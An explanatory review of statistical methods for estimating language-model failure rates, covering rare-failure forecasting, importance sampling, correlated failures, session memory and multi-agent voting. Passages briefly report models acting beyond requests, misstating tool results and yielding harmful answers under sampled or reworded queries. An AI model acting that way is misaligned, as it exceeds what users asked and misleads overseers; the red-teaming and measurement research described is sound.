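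How large each part is in practice remains unclear. Williams and colleagues compared weekly failure rates and found that in the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes to the system prompt rather than from users. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent weeks of traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that 0.056% of the model's replies would be flagged for harassment before other safeguards were applied. It also warns that traffic drifts and that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

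### What categories are still good for

A random sample of use gives one average for one population. Sorting the sampled conversations into categories lets the assessor reweight the results for a different mix, as in HIP-LLM. Take 1,000 graded weekday conversations, 35% of them personal, and reweight them to a weekend mix of 50%. The cost in precision is small. If pᵢ is a category's share of the sample and qᵢ its share of the new mix, and the variance within categories is about equal, the effective sample size is

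n / Σ (qᵢ² / pᵢ)

which comes to about 910. But if a category makes up 2% of the sample and 20% of the new mix, only about 380 of the 1,000 conversations are left in effect. And if the sample contains none of a category, no weight can make up for it.

Rare categories are therefore worth sampling more heavily from the start. In a random sample of 1,400 conversations, a category that makes up 2% of usage gets about 28, and even if all 28 succeed, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 10%. An assessor can test 300 instead and give each a lower weight in the overall failure rate. This helps when a rare kind of request fails fairly often. Failures too rare to appear in a sample need the methods of the next section.

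Unlike an overall failure rate, categories also show developers where the failures are and what to repair. When replayed Codex sessions suggested that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, OpenAI grouped the flagged sessions by the user's situation and the harmful action. After human review, these groups covered 86.4% of the flags. In some of the groups that had grown, GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own or started making changes when the user had only asked a question.

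The published replay results can't yet be reweighted this way because they list failures by type, not by the kind of request. A hospital that knows its staff mostly ask for summaries of patient notes can't use the rate of 322 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies to work out how many to expect in a summary. OpenAI has both the conversations and classifiers that sort them by topic, so it could publish failure rates for each kind of request without releasing any transcripts.

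## Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Some failures are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. If a model gets through 10,000 demands without failing, the 3/n rule bounds its failure probability at about 3 in 10,000. A service with a billion demands a day could meet that bound and still fail 300,000 times a day. Even after ten million demands without a failure, the bound would allow 300 failures a day. Events that nobody observed during development can therefore become prominent in use, as Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*.

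Published safety tests often report zero failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. This result puts an upper bound of about 0.11% on the misgrading rate but doesn't show how far below that the rate lies. To estimate lower rates, an assessor needs to learn more from each test than whether the model failed.

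### How close a query comes to failure

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a single sampled answer to it shows a specified behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. A model that refuses a query a thousand times may still comply on the next attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

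The failure probability λ for one behaviour is the average elicitation probability over the operational profile. A few queries with high probabilities can account for most of that average, and a small test will probably miss them. Jones and colleagues therefore measure how Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, grows at small n and extrapolate that growth to large n.

A probability can't grow past 1, so they first convert each one into a score with no upper limit:

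ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory is the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for the highest scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

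The constants a (which is negative) and b are fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one query in n should exceed. Converting this score back into a probability gives Q(n).

In effect, each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent of Q(n) by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in a thousand has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, one query in 10,000 will exceed 0.2%, one in a million 6.5% and one in a billion 45%. Averaged over all queries, λ is then about 1.3 in a million, or 1,300 failures a day at a billion demands a day. More than 90% of these failures would come from the one query in a thousand with an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and the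 test contained about one such query.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model per query. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 or more queries. The table gives their average errors as factors. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

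| Forecast quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Off by a factor of 50 | 240 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 20 | 330 |

Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability in 86% of cases, compared with 72% over all settings. The average error was a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The line's forecast was too low 34% of the time and the normal curve's 72% of the time, so the line at least erred on the safe side more often.

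A fixed sentence does not represent all the ways of giving dangerous information well. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a telltale keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability of the keyword appearing were off by a factor of only about 1.5, probably because the probabilities were much larger. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

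The deployment in these experiments was at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 10,000 test queries to a billion demands is a factor of 100,000, so the line has to extend two powers of ten further than it did in the experiments. The theory doesn't guarantee that it stays straight. For example, the maxima of normally distributed scores also tend towards the Gumbel family, but a line through the scores' 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels puts the 1-in-a-million level at 5.4 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.8. That error overestimates the risk, but with a tail heavier than exponential, the line would underestimate it.

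### A kind of query the sample lacks

This forecast requires only a way to recognise the behaviour in question, whereas the sum over cells requires a partition of the input space and a correct answer for each query. But the forecast assumes that the riskiest queries in the sample resemble the riskiest queries in use. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both sets of queries from the same generator.

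Even that may not be enough. Suppose one query in a million belongs to a kind that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these, so the line probably describes only the other kinds. A billion queries would contain about a thousand of them and produce about 500 failures.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked the method on real WildChat messages labeled "toxic". Their forecasts of the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven Qwen and Gemma models tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest value among 2,050 others. They also show that the usual fitting procedure makes the line too steep on average, which raises forecasts. This bias is consistent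 with the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which were mostly too high, but on the WildChat prompts it was evidently too weak to offset the effect of the tail's shape.

No forecaster can predict the scores of rare queries if the common ones carry no information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. An early version of the method without safeguards also improved the forecast, but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The final method blocks updates that would raise a risk score. Training against a score can still make it a less reliable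 measure, so they also sampled 8,064 longer answers each from the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 answers and the trained version in none.

### Making rare outputs common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by drawing inputs from a distribution where failures are common and reweighting the results. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied it in transformers with one, two and four layers. These models always choose the most likely token, so only the input is random. For eight artificial input distributions, Wu and Hilton estimated how often the model would output a given token, where the true probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. To find the true values, they used 4.3 billion samples, which still contain only about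 four cases of an output with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

One group of methods searched for inputs that make the token more likely. Another fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated from it. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search methods tended to do best, but a search that finds no suitable input gives an estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) instead applied adaptive multilevel splitting to the activations. Because activations are continuous, the algorithm can take small steps that are impossible with tokens, but its result depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the activations. When they penalised errors in both directions about equally, splitting beat the best older activation method in two of the three models and nearly tied in the third. When they penalised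 underestimates heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to estimate too high, which may be useful for a safety limit.

Angell and colleagues keep the query fixed and study how the model's answers vary between samples. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model fails in 0.01% of answers and the altered model in 5%. Among 500 altered answers there are about 25 failures with an average weight of 0.002, so the estimated failure rate of the original model is 25 × 0.002 / 500, or 0.01%. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 answers to produce ten failures. In their tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires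 access to the model's weights.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a fault remains after fine-tuning meant to remove it. They compare token probabilities before and after fine-tuning to find the direction of the change, then reverse it until the fault becomes common. One of their models had learned to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. At one setting along the reversed path, it wrote the insecure comparison in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12.1%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps back along that path. If, for illustration, the natural logarithm of the failure rate fell by 1.6 per step, the estimated rate for the fine-tuned model would be 1.8 in 100,000, and a 10% error in the slope would change it by a factor of 2.4. They calculate the actual slope from the token probabilities of the sampled failures, so they need only one labelled batch. Of their 41 estimates,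 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

Reweighting can miss a kind of failure that the altered model never produces. Reichherzer and colleagues saw large errors for this reason when the model wrote whole functions, which can go wrong in several ways. A failure rate that is accurate for one query also may not hold for its paraphrases. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For one question, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewrite.

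They then used 30% of these rewrites to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This is an easy test because almost every question had rewrites in both parts and the second part was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

### The limits of testing

All these methods replace missing tests with an assumption about cases that nobody has observed. Engineers of critical software debated this long before language models. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recall that requirements of less than one failure in 10⁹ hours prompted their best-known paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The 1993 paper argues that such requirements are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that the most critical software usually lacks a rigorous demonstration that it meets them.

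By the 3/n rule, establishing an upper bound of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or a thousand computers about 340 years. Under a uniform prior for λ, a system that has handled n demands without a failure has a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half, of handling the next n without a failure. A service with a billion demands a day receives 10,000 demands in about 0.9 seconds, so under the same prior, a clean test of 10,000 demands gives it only about an even chance of getting through its first 0.9 seconds without a failure.

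Other evidence is hard to convert into a probability. Careful development and readable code are good signs, but nobody can derive a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from them. The record of older systems helps little if the new one is very different. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding level, yet recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

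The sceptic's case is stronger for language models. Engineers can check a conventional program against its specification part by part, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and many of its tasks have no complete specification. A straight line fitted to ten scores does not make up for this. If the trend bends just beyond the data, the forecast will be wrong in the range the assessor needs.

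Language models can accumulate operating data faster than aircraft software, because a service with a billion demands a day reaches three billion in three days. But someone has to grade the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 would produce 300,000 false alarms, and it would not count any failures it missed. The failures would also have reached users by then.

Limiting what a failure can do is often more practical. For example, as long as its permissions work, the billing assistant can't change a customer's account however a request is worded, though it can still give bad advice. Zhao wants to derive the reliability required of a model from the requirements for the whole system, including its safeguards. He also separates reliability from safety and security, citing Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), which draws on the engineering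 of critical systems.

### What prior evidence can add

An assessor rarely starts with no knowledge at all. Conservative Bayesian methods, which Zhao lists as candidates for language models, use such knowledge without asking for a complete prior distribution. In a simple version, the assessor states only a probability θ that λ is at most some small value ε. The method then finds the prior that agrees with this statement but gives the least support to the claim that λ is at most p, where p is larger than ε. This prior places the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is at least

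θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the claim is a failure probability of at most one in 10,000, and the assessor is already 90% sure that it is at most one in 100,000. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the assessor can be at least 95.7% sure of the claim. Testing alone would need about 30,000 such demands for 95% confidence, although statistical confidence isn't quite the same as being 95% sure. An assessor who started only 50% sure would need about 33,000 to become 95% sure, so prior evidence this weak saves no testing.

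Passing 10,000 tests adds almost no confidence in a claimed failure probability of one in a billion. Both (1 − ε)ⁿ and (1 − p)ⁿ are practically 1, so confidence after the tests is still about θ, and an assessor who wants it to be 95% must start with about 95%.

That confidence would need its own evidence. An obvious source is the record of an earlier model, and Zhao cites work on replacing a system with one thought to be better. But the assessor would have to show that the new model is no worse on any kind of failure. GPT-5.4, for example, misstated tool results three times as often as its predecessor.

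A record of successful forecasts would be more convincing. Suppose a developer publishes an upper bound on a failure rate before each release and later measures the rate in use. If 59 bounds in a row hold, and the cases are independent, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the method's bounds hold at least 95% of the time. To apply that claim to a new model, the model would also have to resemble the earlier ones. OpenAI's replay study covered only four models, and the results for different failures of one model are hardly independent.

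For conventional software, assessors can also base prior confidence on the chance that a program has no faults. A model that samples from all possible tokens gives every answer a nonzero probability, so λ can't be zero if any possible answer would count as a failure. Developers can rule out particular failures with a filter or a restriction on the model's actions, but then the claim that those failures won't happen depends on evidence about the safeguard.

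### Inputs that someone chooses

Even a perfectly known λ describes only inputs drawn from the operational profile. An attacker looks for an input that makes the model fail and sends it repeatedly. Suppose one ordinary demand in a billion contains a certain string that always causes failure. That string adds only 10⁻⁹ to λ, but an attacker who knows it can make the model fail every time.

The 25 rewrites of the question put to Phi-4 show the difference on a small scale. Getting a harmful answer takes about a million attempts on average with the original wording, about five with the worst rewrite, and at most about 130 with a rewrite picked at random for each attempt. The limit of 130 holds because the worst rewrite alone raises the average probability across the rewrites to at least 0.76%.

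Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability instead of the average, which is closer to what an attacker looks for. But they assume attackers draw their queries from a fixed source and don't adapt to the answers. A search that uses each answer to improve the next query can reach inputs that random draws would practically never produce. Attackers can also use the forecasts. Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget, and chose the better one in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice.

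Zhao concludes that a low average failure probability does not establish safety or security, and that a security claim needs adversarial testing and either worst-case or game-theoretic reasoning. A useful measure would be how much time, money and access a capable attacker needs to cause a given failure. This measure would need updating whenever someone finds an easier attack.

An attack can also become part of ordinary use. If someone publishes a prompt that causes a failure half the time, and one in 10,000 demands uses it, a service with a billion demands a day gets 50,000 additional failures a day.

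## Conversations and groups of agents, where failures are not independent

When thousands of people send the same published prompt, the resulting failures are correlated. The weighted sum λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ still gives the right average, because averages add whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the usual confidence bounds and the formula (1 − λ)ⁿ for the chance of n successes in a row both assume independence, so they can be badly wrong when failures are correlated.

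### Ten conversations per customer

Suppose the company with the billing assistant tests it on 2,000 conversations, ten from each of 200 customers. Some customers have complicated contracts or write confusingly, so an assistant that has failed a customer once is more likely to fail the same customer again. Let the correlation ρ between two conversations with one customer be 0.05. At a failure rate of 1.8%, this means that after one failure, another conversation with the same customer fails with a probability of 6.7%. As with reading questions that share a passage, the variance of the estimate grows, by a factor called the *design effect*:

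1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45

where m is the number of conversations per customer. The 2,000 conversations hold as much information as 2,000/1.45 = 1,379 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1,400 or so that the company needs. It can test about 2,030 conversations instead, or find 1,400 customers and test one conversation with each.

One large group reduces the effective sample size far more. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 conversations come from a single faulty invoice run, again with a correlation of 0.05, and the other 1,700 are unrelated. When group sizes differ, m must be the group size averaged over conversations, Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ, which is about 46 here. The design effect is 3.2, so the 2,000 conversations provide as much information as about 620 independent ones.

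Extra observations from the same source also add less and less information. If the correlation between observations is ρ, a group of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent observations. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark, so the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

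Test prompts written from a common template also form groups. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts. The paper also describes a published result that counts prompts when it should count responses. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, but not how many of all the sampled responses were harmful. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response.

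An assessor who doubts independence but can't estimate ρ can use a cautious bound. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to correlated tests. Salako and Zhao warn that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

### A hidden state that lasts

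Failures within one long session are linked through the model's memory of what came before. HIP-LLM excludes this link by starting every task in a fresh session. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) keeps HIP-LLM's tree of domains and subdomains but drops that restriction.

They assume that the session follows a hidden Markov model with K states, which nobody observes directly. A state might correspond to a clear conversation, or to one cluttered with earlier mistakes. In state s, a task from subdomain j succeeds with probability θⱼₛ. Before the next task, the session moves from state s to state s′ with probability Aₛₛ′, which depends only on the current state and stays the same throughout the session.

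The data are an ordered list of task types and outcomes. A program called a Gibbs sampler fits the model by alternating between two steps. It first uses provisional success rates and transition probabilities to draw a plausible sequence of states for the whole session. A cluster of failures will usually be assigned to a state with a low success rate. It then counts the successes in each state and the moves between states, and draws new success rates and transition probabilities that fit these counts. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues ran 12,000 rounds, discarded the first 2,000 and kept every second one of the rest, which left 5,000 plausible versions of the model.

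The chance of n successes in a row, starting in state s, follows step by step:

Rₛ(1) = θₛ

Rₛ(n) = θₛ Σ Aₛₛ′ Rₛ′(n − 1)

Here θₛ is the success rate in state s, averaged over the mix of tasks. With a single state, the formula reduces to θⁿ, the independent-trials model.

A hypothetical assistant has two states. It succeeds on 98% of tasks in the good state and 50% in the bad state. Per task, it has a 1% chance of moving from good to bad and a 9% chance of moving back, so it spends 90% of its time in the good state and succeeds on 93.2% of tasks overall.

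| Successes in a row | Independent trials at 93.2% | Two hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 10 | 49% | 69% |
| 20 | 24% | 51% |

Both models predict the same number of failures in the long run. With hidden states, the failures cluster, so more runs have none. But after a user sees one failure, the chance of another on the next task is 34%, instead of 6.8%.

When failures are positively dependent and the average success rate is known, the independent-trials model underestimates the chance of a failure-free run. If an assessor has to estimate the rate from a few long sessions, the model understates the uncertainty in the estimate.

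### What the sessions showed

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 the four benchmarks used for HIP-LLM. Each language model answered all the reading questions in one continuous conversation, BoolQ first and then RACE-H, and all the coding problems in another. To choose the number of states, the researchers fitted the statistical model to the first 70% of each session and calculated how much probability it gave to the outcomes in the remaining 30%. They chose three states for Claude's reading session and GPT-5.2's coding session, and one state, which means independent outcomes, for the other two.

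The three states in Claude's reading session had success rates of 95%, 16% and 66%. They persisted for about 45, 16 and 21 tasks on average, respectively, according to the published transition probabilities.

The evidence that these states exist is thin. On Claude's held-out reading questions, the three-state model made the actual outcomes only 1.24 times as probable as the one-state model did (log probabilities of −72.215 and −72.427). For GPT-5.2's coding session, the factor was 1.31. When Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues simulated independent outcomes, the two kinds of model differed by a factor of 1.35, which they call nearly identical. When they simulated dependent outcomes, the factor was over a billion.

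They rely more on the width of the intervals. For Claude's reading questions, the hidden Markov model gives a much wider range for the success rate than HIP-LLM does, which they attribute to sequential dependence. Most of the extra width seems to come from fitting three states, whether or not the data contain them. When they shuffled the outcomes at random, which removes any effect of order, the three-state model's 95% interval grew from 21.8 to 22.8 percentage points. In the simulation with independent outcomes, its interval was 14.6 points wide, compared with 2.6 for the independent model.

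The published states are also hard to reconcile with the estimated success rate of 89%. Over a long enough session, the published transition probabilities imply a success rate of only about 69%. Because all three states are equally likely at the start of a session, the model predicts a success rate of 59% for the first task. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues argue that this starting assumption matters less as a session gets longer, but most people's sessions are short.

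The two reliability models are compared only on the next task. The hidden Markov model gives the two language models average probabilities of 13.0% and 14.6% of succeeding at 20 tasks in a row. If trials were independent, Claude's estimated success rates of 89.3% for reading and 65.6% for coding would give about 8.9%, using HIP-LLM's domain weights. Some of the gap comes from uncertainty about the rates, which also raises HIP-LLM's averages for long runs. These figures also assume that all 20 tasks belong to one domain. If a user mixed reading and coding within a run, the probability under independent trials would be only 4.7%.

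Better evidence for dependence comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which found that a model's past errors make further errors more likely when they stay in its context. Asking the model to check itself did not fully fix this, but keeping only the most recent turns in its context helped considerably. The effect may be weaker in newer systems. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Sinha and colleagues found that it disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

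A hidden Markov model can't show whether one failure caused the next, because in its equations a failure depends only on the current state and has no influence on the state that follows. Developers need to know the cause, since deleting a wrong answer from the history helps if that answer causes later errors, but does nothing if the session has reached a hard stretch. A model in which success depends directly on earlier outcomes would better suit sessions where one error leads to another.

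### Three agents and a vote

Developers often try to make a system more reliable by having several agents do the same task. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) extended HIP-LLM to such systems in *More Agents, More Reliable?* and tested it on a pipeline that looks up chemical hazards. The user enters a substance, one agent finds its page at the European Chemicals Agency, another captures the page as images, and a "safety agent" reads the official hazard statements from them. Each substance counts as one demand, and the answer fails unless the set of statements matches the official record exactly.

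The study concerns the last step. Three safety agents, built on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, read the same saved pages, and the system keeps every hazard statement that a majority of them report. Tunctürk and colleagues divided substances into those with one hazard statement and those with several, and assumed that users ask about them in the proportion 20 to 80. (A company couldn't sort its own requests this way, because the number of statements is part of the answer.)

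Each agent a has its own failure probability θₐₖ in each subdomain k. The estimates use HIP-LLM's priors, including the pooling between subdomains. Neither GPT-5-mini nor Qwen failed on substances with one statement, but the upper limit there is 13.7% for Qwen and 7.6% for GPT-5-mini because Qwen did much worse on other substances. These limits show only how much the average estimate changes with the prior and don't include sampling error.

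For the usage shares, the paper proposes the imprecise Dirichlet model. If mₖ of M logged requests belong to subdomain k, its expected share lies between

mₖ/(M + s) and (mₖ + s)/(M + s)

where s is the weight of the prior, expressed as a number of imaginary requests. With s = 2 and 10 out of 50 requests, the range is 19.2% to 23.1%. A subdomain that nobody has asked about yet gets 0% to 3.8%, so the method leaves some room for new kinds of request. But the range again covers only the choice of prior. The ordinary sampling margin for 10 out of 50 is about 11 percentage points in either direction. Tunctürk and colleagues had no usage log and never applied this part of the method.

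A *structure function* turns the agents' failure probabilities into one for the system:

θ_sys,k = θ_V + (1 − θ_V) Φₖ

Φₖ is the probability that at least two of the three agents fail, and θ_V is the probability that the voting step fails. Adding more agents can't make the system fail less often than the voting step does. Treating any two agent failures as a wrong result is usually pessimistic, since two agents that omit different statements can still produce a correct one.

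Tunctürk and colleagues submitted nine substances ten times to each agent. The last column weights the two subdomains by their assumed shares.

| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
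| Vote, calculated from the agents | – | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, as observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote was much better than the two weaker agents but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini, which never failed. The vote corrected 36 of 37 failures by single agents. In the remaining case, a server error removed Gemini's answer, so the system kept a statement only if both remaining agents reported it, and Qwen omitted one. The structure function has no term for a missing agent, so the calculation does not account for this kind of failure, the only one observed for the vote.

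Voting is still a sensible precaution for a developer who doesn't know which agent is best, and nine substances are too few to find out. Qwen's 30 failures came from failing all ten runs on each of three substances, and Gemini's seven were all on one substance. For Qwen, ten runs on a substance gave no more information than one, so the design effect was at its maximum of 10. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, GPT-5-mini's range widened to 0.4–33.5% and the calculated range for the vote widened to 4.8–40.7%, which is too wide to tell the two apart.

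### Agents that fail together

Voting helps only if the agents tend to fail on different demands. For a group of three agents, Tunctürk and colleagues use γ for the share of the strongest agent's failures that have a common cause and make all three agents fail together. They treat the remaining failures as independent. If each agent fails on 10% of demands, the vote fails on 2.8% when γ is 0, 5.8% when γ is 0.5, and 10% when γ is 1. Three copies of one model with the same prompt could come close to a γ of 1, where adding agents does not reduce the failure rate.

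In the case study, γ has little effect because the formula ties the common cause to the strongest agent, which almost never failed. With a perfect voting step, raising γ from 0 to 1 moves the lower limit on the vote's failure probability from 3.47% to 3.49%, and the upper limit from 6.1% to 7.1%. The formula treats the other failures of the two weaker agents as independent, even though two failing agents are enough to lose a vote. Each pair of agents therefore needs its own measure of shared failure. If Gemini and Qwen had shared a base model and Gemini's failures had all fallen on demands where Qwen also failed, the lower limit would be about 8%.

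The experiment can't show whether Gemini and Qwen fail independently. If they did, we would expect both to fail in about three runs, and there were no such runs. But Gemini failed on one of the seven substances and Qwen on three, so the probability that they would have no substance in common by chance is 4/7.

Studies with more questions find strong correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same answer a third of the time if they chose at random. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an architecture, and between more accurate models. Errors can also be correlated across developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation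 of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the design effect, averaging the three models' forecasts is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent ones.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because even unrelated models will choose the same wrong option if it is especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong answer. That comparison helps explain why the models agree, but the reason does not affect a vote, since two identical wrong answers outvote one correct answer either way.

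Shared weaknesses make a vote among agents less reliable, but they help when agents divide a task and every part has to be right. If five agents each do one part and each fails 2% of the time, the system fails on 9.6% of demands when their failures are independent and on only 2% when they always coincide. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that with independent errors, dividing a task among n agents multiplies the failure probability by at most n. It also quotes measured factors of 17.2 for agents working separately and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. A factor larger than the number of agents would mean that the proof's assumptions did not hold in that system.

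### When the agent chooses its next input

When an agent searches the web, edits files and runs programs, each action changes what it reads next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that testers can fix the scenario and the available tools but have less control over what the agent retrieves, so they can't easily tell whether a difference in results comes from the condition they set or from the material the agent found.

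A weighted sum over single steps does not work when failures depend on one another. For example, two versions of a hypothetical coding agent might each start some steps from working code and others from code that its own earlier edits have broken.

| | Old agent: share of steps | Old agent: failures | New agent: share of steps | New agent: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | 80% | 1% | 50% | 0.8% |
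| Broken code | 20% | 10% | 50% | 8% |
| All steps | 100% | 2.8% | 100% | 4.4% |

The new agent fails less often than the old one in both situations but more often overall, because it breaks the code more often and then has to work with the broken code. An assessor who combined the new agent's failure rates with the old agent's usage shares would predict 2.2%, half the true rate.

The cell-based method needs weights that describe the users and failure rates that describe the model. An assessor can then measure usage from old records and reuse it for a new model. Here, however, the shares in the records depend partly on how the old agent behaved. A change in reliability also can't be divided into a model part and a usage part as it was earlier, because testing the new agent on the old agent's inputs puts it in situations it might never have created.

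Chat assistants have a milder form of the problem. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe a coding session in which 70% of requests are to write code and 30% are to debug it. Their model treats these shares as given, but an assistant that writes worse code will receive more requests to debug it. They acknowledge this feedback loop but leave it out of the model.

### A whole mission as one demand

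For agents, Zhao suggests treating a complete mission as the unit of assessment, from the first instruction to a defined end. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes an agent's task in a form that suits this. The task consists of a written instruction, a starting state, a set of tools and a check that decides whether the goal was reached. The probability of one particular course of events is then

P(start) × Π M(action | history) × E(next input | history, action)

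where M describes the agent and E how files, websites and people respond to it. The agent appears only in M, so P(start) can serve as the operational profile. Everything the agent brings on itself during the mission counts towards its failure probability for that start. In the coding example, the assessor would sample programming jobs and record how many each agent completed, without needing to know how often either one broke the code.

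Assessing whole sessions restores the weighted sum and removes the need to model memory within a session. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues considered this approach but objected that one result per session doesn't show how performance changes during the session. Losing that detail makes it harder for a developer to find the cause of failures, but it doesn't weaken a claim about how often users get what they asked for.

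Steps within one mission depend on each other, so they can't count as separate tests. Counting only whole missions makes the sample much smaller. A claim of at most one failure in a thousand, which requires 3,000 failure-free tests, then requires 3,000 failure-free missions. At 100 steps and half an hour per mission, that is 300,000 steps and 1,500 hours of operation.

A mission also needs a stricter check than a simple chat answer does. The check in *ReliabilityBench* compares the final state with the starting state, so an agent that sent a confidential file to a stranger before reaching a correct result could pass. Zhao wants the assessment to include intermediate actions and side effects. Assessors must also decide how to count missions in which the agent gives up, asks for help or runs out of time, since agents partly control when their missions end.

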